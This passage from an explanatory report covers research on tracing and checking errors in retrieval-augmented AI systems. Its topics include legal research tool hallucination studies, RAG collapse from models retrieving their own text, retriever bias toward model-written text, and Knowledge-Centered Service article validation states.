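Among the unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught and could trace, it attributed only 32% of the errors in the book summaries to the final step, 47% to the step before that, and 20% to the first summaries. For the news, it attributed 22% to the final answer, 41% to the reports on groups of related entities, and the rest to other intermediate steps.

By VeriTrail's own verdicts, a checker that compared the final text only with its immediate inputs would have passed about two-thirds of these errors on the books and more than three-quarters on the news. An organisation should therefore count a claim as supported only when the evidence comes from an original source, because a model-written summary may contain the same mistake as the claim.

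The exact percentages are less certain. Each run of VeriTrail supplied only 24 to 32 such claims on average, and nobody labelled by hand where the errors began. Metropolitansky and Larson compared runs with different settings and models, which largely identified the same steps as the source of the most errors. But all the runs used the same tracing rule, so they could all contain the same mistake. If VeriTrail wrongly classifies a claim as supported by a summary, it may trace the error to the wrong step.

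An organisation can trace a claim only if it keeps the intermediate texts and a record of what the model wrote each one from. The book summaries in an earlier dataset lacked some of this material, so Metropolitansky and Larson had to generate new ones. VeriTrail also assumes that the texts at the start of the graph are correct. If the shop saves the faulty guide in its knowledge base and a model later uses it to answer a question, the trail will end at the guide unless the shop has kept the link to the manual.

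### Splitting an answer into claims

VeriTrail's verdicts also depend on the claims it starts with. Splitting an answer makes it harder for a true part to hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can obscure a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model accepted complex claims on partial evidence when the claims had not been fully split. VeriTrail made a similar mistake with the claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine. The model detected that the evidence covered only the member states but still passed the whole claim.

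Splitting gave no reliable gain in the *MiniCheck* tests, however, and later studies suggest why. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting on rumours from Twitter. A model that judged whole claims had a macro F1 of 56.4%. Giving it the parts of each claim, with all the evidence repeated for every part, raised this to 58.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. The score rose to 62.7% when people had matched each part with its own evidence and the model also received the correct verdict on each part. With matched evidence but without those verdicts, it fell to 54.9%. On a broader fact-checking test with neither matched evidence nor verdicts on the parts, splitting lowered macro F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%.

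Whether splitting claims helps also depends on the strength of the checker. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) split Wikipedia claims into about four parts each and searched for evidence on every part. The balanced accuracy of AlignScore, the weaker checker, rose from 54.8% to 56.9%, while that of MiniCheck, the stronger one, fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. Simpler claims are easier to judge, which helps a strong checker less, but each additional claim requires another search and adds another chance of error.

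Some of the errors come from the splitter. In their earlier work on Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and had a model judge the results. Depending on the splitter, 0.8% to 10.9% of the extracted claims did not follow from the answer, so a checker would be judging statements that were not in the answer. VeriScore had the lowest rate but captured only 56.1% of the checkable details. Claimify had a rate of 1.0% and captured 87.6% of the details, which would still leave about one in eight unchecked.

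Lost context can make a checker reject an accurate claim, as in the John Smith example, or accept a claim on irrelevant evidence. For example, a splitter might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence calling someone named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A search could then find a different Miller who designs buildings. Metropolitansky and Larson measured a related problem by restoring the missing context and checking each claim again. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims.

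Human readers found fewer problems when they judged claims by their wording. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's authors reviewed 410 extracted claims. One misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. The difference may be partly because readers can easily spot an unexplained "he", but not a limit that the splitter has removed if the remaining claim still makes sense. The shop's staff should therefore compare a sample of extracted claims with the original answers.

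### Misleading answers made of supported claims

An answer can mislead a customer even if the splitter works perfectly and every claim passes. Suppose the shop refunds customers only after it has received and inspected a return. An answer might read, "We refund the full price. You post the item back to us. We inspect it." The article supports each sentence, but the customer will expect the money before she posts the item.

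Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test from this kind of error in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy before she leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

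Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a faithful summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 50.5% for FactScore, which splits text into small facts, and 56.6% for AlignScore, which works sentence by sentence. GPT-4o mini, the model FactScore used in this test, reached only 64.2% even when it read the whole summary at once. The researchers also built a checker that compares the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat the claim-by-claim methods by over 8%.

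Leaving something out can have the same effect. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for claims that a passage supports until the reader learns of a missing condition. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of models lost some of the facts of news stories while discussing them. The remaining facts could mislead if the models had dropped a caveat or contrary evidence, even when they had kept much of the rest. Repeated summarising carries a similar risk. The coffee machine guide might correctly tell owners to descale every 30 days but omit the instruction to let the machine cool first.

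VeriTrail checks each claim separately, so it would miss both kinds of error. The shop could also list the warnings and exceptions in the manual and look for each one in the finished guide. An employee should also read the whole guide in order, since the list won't help catch steps in the wrong order.

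## Legal research tools: wrong answers from a curated database

American lawyers search collections far larger than the shop's knowledge base, which a handful of staff maintain. Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, and its rival LexisNexis hold court rulings, statutes and commentary, and they flag rulings that later courts have rejected. Both companies also sell RAG tools that answer questions from these collections. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

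### What the Stanford study found

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions before running them, so they couldn't pick only questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy depended on place or date, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

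In spring 2024 the researchers pasted each question by hand into three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search case law and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides that Thomson Reuters' own lawyers write and maintain. People with legal training then sorted the answers into three groups:

- accurate, if the answer was correct and cited valid sources for its main points;
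- incomplete, if the tool refused, missed the question or gave a correct answer without sources;
- hallucinated, if the answer contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as supporting it.

Another person relabelled 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
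| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools, so retrieval did help. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it didn't fully answer most questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, answers as long as Westlaw's would raise the share of its answers containing errors from 17% to about 26%. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

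Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, because lawyers need research tools most for those. Their rates therefore show that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, but they do not measure how often a lawyer would encounter one in a normal week.

### Vendors' replies and later tests

The rates also describe older versions of the tools. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and restated its claim: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates both companies' newer products, Lexis Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, then granted it after they published their first results. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI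 solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters now recommends independent testing and cites a study by the company Vals.ai that compared CoCounsel and other tools with a control group of lawyers.

Newer models do better in systems that researchers have built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The best system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims about the EU regulation were faulty, but its answers averaged 18 claims, so 20% of answers contained an error. When GPT-5 used a search method based on meaning, 36% did.

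These figures don't show that commercial tools have improved since 2024. The systems searched only two bodies of law, and just three of the 317 questions depended on jurisdiction or date, compared with 70 of the 202 in the Stanford study. Errors from outdated or inapplicable law therefore had little chance to appear.

### Real citations that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it states the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't apply or doesn't support the statement. In their example, an answer says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement is true and the link opens a real case, so the citation would count as "hallucination-free" under LexisNexis's narrow promise, but a lawyer who copied it into a brief would be citing the wrong authority.

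Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than checkers do, requiring the cited source to govern the question as well as support the statement. If a tool accurately reports a ruling from the wrong state, a checker should accept the claim as supported, but Magesh and colleagues would label the answer misgrounded.

Lawyers have also noticed unsupported citations in everyday use. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. One interview can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a user can find such an error by opening the case and reading it.

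### Errors that a claim-to-source check can miss

Magesh and colleagues also examined what caused each hallucination. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant ruling, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis's. A good checker should catch many of these, because the cited text contradicts the answer. Inapplicable authority, meaning a source that a later court had overruled or one from the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of Lexis's hallucinations, 34% of Practical Law's and 23% of Westlaw's. A checker is much less likely to catch these errors, because the source may fully support the claim.

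A wrong answer can pass every routine check, as one from Lexis+ AI shows. The researchers asked about abortion law in a trial run left out of their totals. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Supreme Court had ruled that a state may not place an "undue burden" on abortion. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, and judges now apply a more lenient test called rational basis review. Lexis+ AI still answered with the undue burden test and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

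1. Does the cited case exist? Yes.
2. Has a court overturned it? No, and Lexis displayed a positive symbol beside it.
3. Does its text support the claim? *Reynolds* describes the *Casey* test, so a checker would probably accept the claim.
4. Is the rule still law? No, because it comes from *Casey*.

A program that checks only the linked document would miss the mistake. It would also have to identify *Casey* as the origin of the rule and look up that case's status.

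In another error, Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, citing *Byrd v. State*. The ruling describes that law but then strikes it down. A checker given only the description would accept the claim, but it should reject the claim if given the whole ruling.

Rulings also summarise what each side argued. In a dispute about the online game Second Life, the court noted that the company behind the game had "announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". Westlaw's tool attributed that recognition to the court. A careful checker could detect the misattribution, but one that relies on matching words could easily miss it. The error becomes undetectable if a claim splitter shortens the sentence to "Participants have full intellectual property protection" and the retrieved extract leaves out who said so.

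A rule can also be current and correctly quoted but not apply to the person asking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool could answer yes and cite the rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The shop could make the same mistake if it had different return periods in Britain and Germany, because an article about British returns could fully support the answer "You have 30 days" even when the customer lives in Berlin.

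Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking whether the source for each important claim exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. A groundedness checker tests only whether the source supports the claim. The other checks require information the passage may not contain, such as the user's location, the date and the later history of the ruling. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels only on 18 answers they had written themselves, so they have not shown how often existing tools fail each check.

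Filtering out bad sources can also go wrong. Westlaw's tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, and doesn't cite cases that carry a warning. If so, the filter hides the source of the error but leaves the error in the answer. Outdated documents have to be excluded, or clearly marked, before the model reads them.

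### When the right source is missing

A tool may cite an inapplicable case because its search didn't find the right one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this situation with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five descriptions matched what the court had decided in that case, or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

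GPT-4o mini chose a wrong description in 85.6% of those passages, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 37.8%. Jev, the decision model, had the lowest rate at 30.1%, but it answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the passages where the correct description was on the list, compared with 4.2% for Gemini.

When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model agreed, wrong choices fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the right description was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

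### A checker for legal answers

Thomson Reuters has also studied automatic checking. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at its research lab built a collection of 1,558 answers to 573 legal questions. GPT-4 wrote the grounded answers from retrieved documents, and legal professionals verified them. The researchers had GPT-4o make small changes to create ungrounded versions. In one original answer, the duty to preserve evidence ends when the litigation is resolved or when a party "no longer reasonably anticipates litigation". The altered version replaces the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss.

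The best method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims from both the answer and the documents and then compare the two lists. Its macro F1 was 0.80 on the tuning data and 0.774 on the 316 test answers, of which it misjudged about 71. It took 26 seconds per answer. Simply asking GPT-4o whether the answer was grounded took about two seconds and scored 0.755. Neither tested version of Vectara's classifier scored above 0.59.

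The models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But the collection tests only whether an answer matches the retrieved documents, so a model with a perfect score could still make the *Casey* error.

### Invented cases and misused ones in court

Courts have received filings that cite inapplicable cases and filings that cite cases that don't exist. Invented cases became a famous problem in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases made up by ChatGPT. General chatbots still invent cases when they answer without searching. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired a case name with another case's reference, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with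 a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

Looking up a citation in a complete database shows whether the case was invented, but a person or a model has to read the case to tell whether it is misused. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from briefs and had GPT-5 check them using search tools. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 40.8% of its flags, across all types of error, were correct.

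Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with fabricated or suspect AI content. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. By November 2026 the total had reached 2,292, from more than 40 countries, according to Hobbs and Hinson.

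Demir reports that 933 (42%) of the 2,203 cases listed on 19 October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. That figure doesn't measure the errors of Westlaw and Lexis, because chatbots without a legal database also misdescribe real cases.

One sanctions case does involve a curated tool. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealed a drug offender's longer sentence. His staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and he hadn't properly verified its citations. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority they questioned was real, but three of the brief's quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also said the court had reversed a similar penalty in an earlier case, but the court had upheld that penalty.

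A simple text search would have caught the three quotations, but not the reversed outcome. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and that lawyers must verify citations even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

Invented cases have also entered the curated databases. The judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's fictitious rulings to his own opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fictitious ruling's full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other invented cases. Within days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added a warning. By June 2026, Westlaw carried such warnings on 797 decisions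 and Lexis on 889, but both still occasionally linked an invented case name to the real case that shared its citation.

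## Experiments in which models retrieve text written by models

The fictitious ruling entered Westlaw and Lexis from outside, in an opinion written by a real judge. A knowledge base can also pick up errors from the model that uses it to answer questions. Suppose the shop's model mistakenly tells a customer she has 60 days to return an item, and the checker misses the error. An employee likes the clear wording and saves the answer as a new help article, "How long do I have to return an item?"

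A month later, another customer asks the same question. The search retrieves the new article, and the model answers "60 days" and cites it. The checker accepts the answer, this time correctly, because the new article does support "60 days". The answer has circular support, meaning its evidence is an earlier copy of the same answer.

The original article still gives 30 days, but a checker may still pass an answer of 60. MiniCheck, for example, passes a claim if any chunk of the text supports it. If staff save three more answers based on the new article, four articles will give 60 days and only one will give 30. According to *When AI summaries become your sources* (2026), repetition can make a claim look established even when every version comes from the same mistake.

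### A system that saves its own answers

Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, automated this process and used a checker to decide what to save. The system adds an answer to its knowledge base if the answer passes three tests:

- an entailment model compares each sentence with the retrieved documents, and the average of the best scores is at least 0.65;
- the citations point to documents that the search actually retrieved;
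- the answer is not nearly identical to a document already in the collection.

The system saved an average of 140 answers per run, compared with 500 for a version that saved everything. The share of questions for which the search found a closely matching document rose from 20.3% to 40.6%. Chinthala calls the method safe but did not measure whether the saved answers were true. A false answer matches its question about as closely as a true one, so saving false answers would also raise the share of close matches.

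As with a score based on the share of supported claims, one wrong deadline can slip through. If three sentences about refunds score 0.95 and "You have 60 days" scores 0, the average is

(3 × 0.95 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.71

and the system saves the whole answer. It may then retrieve that answer and use it to check later ones. Chinthala tested 500 questions per dataset and did not study how the collection would change over a longer period.

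### RAG collapse

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran this kind of loop for up to 30 rounds on 1,019 questions, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" For each question, they started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited.

In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its current sources. The researchers then had it expand one or more of those answers into online articles without changing the content, and used the articles as sources in later rounds. They call these articles self-authored because the same model wrote them and answers from them. They tried three designs, and the table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT was using at the time.

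| Design | Change in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Other questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-authored articles replace every source | 10 | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace One | A self-authored article replaces one original source | 20 | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search | A self-authored article joins a pool that keeps the originals, and a search picks the ten best-matching chunks | 30 | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

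Comparison questions asked about named things, such as restaurants or products. Druck and Smith counted such a question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. The other questions were broader, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?" These counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases.

Across all designs and models, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model saw any article it had written. In one of the larger experiments with the Search design, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. When the researchers ran the process without adding the model's own articles, as a control, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce, so repetition alone did not cause the collapse.

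The answers also changed as they converged. When asked for the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 at first named some in every answer and others only occasionally. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half the answers now appeared in all of them, while another who had appeared often no longer appeared in any. Nine runs of the same question ended with different sets of streamers. The final answer therefore depends partly on chance, so agreement among later answers is poor evidence that they are the best.

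A single article was often enough to start the process. After one replacement, 22.8% of the comparison questions in Replace One had collapsed, compared with 28.7% in Replace All, where the model had already written every source itself. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in 69% to 98% of runs, depending on the model and the type of question.

### Testing for self-preference

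To find out why one article had so much influence, Druck and Smith looked at the second round of Replace One, when a self-authored article first competes with original pages. The model cited the self-authored articles 38.9% of the time. It cited original pages 9.4% of the time if an AI-text detector classified them as at least partly machine-written, and 7.4% if the detector classified them as human-written, so a general preference for machine-written text would explain little of the difference.

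The self-authored articles might have been better sources. GPT-5.2 rated every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and how directly it answered the question. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, though not on accuracy. Druck and Smith then compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these 193 sources, the model cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the original pages.

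In a regression that accounted for all eight ratings, self-authorship still raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points (95% interval 23 to 29), while machine authorship of an original page had no measurable effect.

This is good evidence that the ratings do not explain the preference, but the preference's cause is unclear. The model may favour its own style or a source that agrees with the answer it would have given anyway. A self-authored article also combines material from several original pages, so it may support more sentences of the new answer than any one of those pages. The thoroughness rating should capture some of that advantage, but a five-point scale is coarse. Druck and Smith suggest giving one model articles written by another, or adding an article that states a different answer.

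### Questions with and without a right answer

The questions in *RAG Collapse* have no single right answer. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because their answers should already agree. The shop wants every customer to get the same refund period, so convergence on "30 days" would be a success. The experiment shows that self-authored articles can displace other sources, but it does not measure whether answers become less accurate.

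The simulations also make collapse easier than it would be on the web. They add no new human-written pages, and two of the three designs assume that the search will find the self-authored articles. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI search results. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that the firm therefore has a stake in the subject, and that the simulations do not prove that real AI search is collapsing.

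An older experiment did use questions with known answers. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) took 200 questions from each of four public collections and had five language models answer them over ten rounds. After each round, the researchers added the answers to the documents the models could retrieve in the next. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results in every collection.

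Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but individual answers became fixed. In the later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. When the models answered a question wrongly in the tenth round, the top five search results almost never contained the right answer. The same thing could happen with the shop's 60-day article, because each saved copy would make the correct article harder to find.

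### Retrieval collapse and stable accuracy

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) gradually added machine-written pages to a collection and measured how many of them the search returned. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant, and found ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 new pages per question by combining material from the originals. They prompted it to write like a search-optimisation specialist.

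The researchers added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. They ranked the pages once by keywords and once with a language model, and had GPT-5-nano answer from the top ten.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of top ten, keyword ranking | Answer accuracy | Synthetic share of top ten, model ranking | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
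| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

A random selection from the final pool would have been 67% synthetic, so both rankings selected synthetic pages more often than chance would, yet accuracy barely changed. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

A model judge found that 66.8% of the synthetic pages agreed with the known answer to the question, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. Some of the originals that did not agree may not have contained the answer. GPT-5-nano wrote each synthetic page from an original, never from another synthetic page, so errors could not build up over several generations.

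An organisation that monitors only accuracy would miss this change in its sources. Suppose the shop has one approved refund article and two model-written rewrites of it, all giving a refund period of 30 days. A test using customer questions finds no errors. The shop then cuts the period to 14 days and edits the approved article, but nobody remembers to update the rewrites, so two of the three sources are now wrong.

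Average accuracy can also hide an error that affects few questions. If two of the shop's 200 test questions are about refund periods, getting both wrong lowers the score by only one percentage point. The shop would learn more by also tracking how many of the retrieved and cited passages were written by a model. To do that, it needs to record who or what wrote each article and from which sources.

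### Do retrievers prefer model-written text?

The search itself may favour model-written text. Yu and colleagues had their model include distinctive keywords, so their results could reflect either such a preference or good search optimisation. Other researchers have compared human-written passages with model-written versions with the same meaning. Many neural retrievers, which compare meaning rather than exact words, rank the model-written version higher. Keyword-based methods show no uniform preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

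In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) call this preference "an inherent issue" in neural retrievers built on language models. They explain it in terms of perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which is usually low for model-written text. They had a model rewrite documents with different amounts of randomness and found that the more predictable versions tended to get higher relevance scores.

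They then estimated how perplexity affects relevance scores for six retrievers on three collections. Lower perplexity significantly raised the scores in 10 of the 18 cases. But their method assumes that whether a human or a model wrote a text affects its score only through perplexity. If model-written text also differs in other ways that raise its score, the estimated effect of perplexity wrongly includes the effects of those differences.

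Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, argue that retrievers acquire their preference for model-written text from training on examples of relevant passages. Before this training, Contriever, one of the retrievers they tested, ranked the relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries on a collection of scientific claims and the model-written version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

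Some results fit that account less well. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two collections, for eight comparisons in total. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight showed a preference for model-written text, but in three of the eight the training had moved the retriever towards human-written text. Perplexity was no better an explanation, because the passage that was more predictable under the retriever's own language model got the higher score only about half the time.

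In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels leaned towards model-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant were more predictable and used slightly more specific words than the other passages. Model-written passages have both traits, so a retriever that learns to favour these traits will also favour model-written text.

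The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the irrelevant passages used in training with passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions. The relevant and irrelevant examples then differed less in style, and the average preference for model-written text fell from 0.097 to 0.023, on a scale where 1 means that only model-written passages appear in the top five. But the retriever also became less accurate, and changing the examples could have altered more than style. Huang and colleagues therefore call relevance training a plausible contributor, not the sole cause.

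The evidence that a preference for model-written text depends on training is stronger than the evidence that all neural retrievers share it. The shop will probably use a retriever that someone else trained, so the retriever may have this preference either way. The shop can check by adding model-written rewrites of a few articles to a test copy of its knowledge base and counting how often each version ranks first.

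### How model collapse differs

Model collapse happens when developers train new models on text written by earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate use of such text caused irreversible defects, in which rare kinds of content disappeared from the models' output. Druck and Smith illustrate the mechanism with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die contain no 2 about 16% of the time, since (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. If someone builds a new die to match ten rolls without a 2, it will never land on 2, and neither will any die modelled on it.

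In these retrieval experiments, the collapse occurred as the documents changed, without any retraining of the model, so the effects can appear as soon as the search finds a new page. Search Engine Journal reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post inventing a hot-dog-eating championship and ranking himself first among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Because a person wrote the post, the example shows how quickly retrieval can spread an error, but not how a model reinforces its own errors.

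Keeping the original material has a different effect in training than in retrieval. A study described in *When AI summaries become your sources* found that models did not deteriorate from training on generated text when developers kept the original training data alongside each new batch. In the Search design of *RAG Collapse*, the original pages stayed in the pool throughout, but about three-quarters of the runs with GPT-5.2 Chat still collapsed. The model saw only ten chunks at a time, so an original page had no influence unless the search selected it.

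The shop can undo the damage by deleting the faulty articles, which is much easier than retraining a model, but it has to find them first. Druck and Smith note that AI-text detectors are easy to fool and work poorly on text from unfamiliar models. A detector would also miss an article that an employee wrote in her own words from the model's answer. The best time to record an article's provenance is therefore when somebody saves it. Rules on validation or model-written text can also keep the article out of the approved content at that point.

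## Knowledge-Centered Service: marking which articles have been validated

Many support teams already mark each help article to show how far they trust it, and such a mark could have kept the saved 60-day answer away from later customers. One widely used marking scheme is part of Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), a method in which the staff who answer customers also write and correct the articles. They first search for an existing article, improve it if necessary, and write a new one only if they find nothing. In April 2026, the nonprofit Consortium for Service Innovation (2026), which maintains the method, renamed it Knowledge-Centered Success and released a new guide under that name. The guide draws on more than thirty years of members' experience, mostly in customer support and internal help desks.

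### The three fields of article state

In the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2*, three fields make up an article's state.

| Field | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure the team is of the content and structure | Work in Progress, Not Validated, Validated, Archived |
| Audience | Who can see the article | Internal, Within a Domain, Partners, Customers, Public |
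| Governance | Who can create or change it | Experience Based, Compliance Based |

A Work in Progress article describes a problem that nobody has solved yet. Once the article has an answer, it becomes Not Validated or Validated. To validate it, a trained employee must be confident in the answer, and the article must meet the team's content standard. Her confidence can come from a customer who confirmed that the answer worked, from reproducing the problem herself, or from experience.

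Trainees, called Candidates, can create and edit only Not Validated articles, which a coach then reviews. Contributors have more training and can validate articles themselves. Only Publishers, who are more senior, should edit Validated articles. Anyone else who spots a fault flags the article and sets it back to Not Validated.

Any signed-in community member can improve an Experience Based article, such as one on descaling a coffee machine. Compliance Based articles, such as the shop's refund article, cover policy, regulation or law. Only designated people can create or edit them, but everyone should be able to flag a mistake.

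The Consortium recommends archiving a worthless article instead of deleting it. Staff link each support case to the article that resolved it, and deleting the article would break the link. An archived article no longer appears in ordinary searches, but staff can still open it from the old case or restore it. For companies that must be able to show exactly what they recommended to a customer, the Consortium suggests copying the article into the case or keeping its earlier versions. If a customer says the shop promised her 60 days, staff can then look up what she was shown.

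Because audience and confidence are separate fields, customers may see articles that nobody has validated. Some Consortium members use a "conveyor belt" that makes an article visible outside the organisation five days after staff reuse it for the third time, validated or not, unless somebody intervenes. The Consortium considers this a temporary measure for teams still learning the method. Even so, a model that answers from everything customers can see may use unvalidated articles.

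### How ServiceNow sets the fields

ServiceNow sells help desk software with an optional add-on for KCS. According to ServiceNow's *Managing KCS article states* (2026), the software fills in an article's confidence field based on the article's stage and the publisher's role.

| Stage in ServiceNow | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Draft, in review or scheduled | Work in Progress |
| Published by a Contributor, Publisher or coach | Validated |
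| Published by anyone else | Not Validated |
| Awaiting retirement, or Outdated because a newer version exists | Same as when published |
| Retired | Archived |

The automatic "Validated" therefore shows who published the article but doesn't prove that anyone tested the answer. Contributors, Publishers, coaches and knowledge administrators can change the value by hand. Anyone with permission to contribute to an article can change its governance field, so that field is less protected. The shop would have to watch for an employee relabelling its refund policy as Experience Based.

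### Validation through use, or approval first

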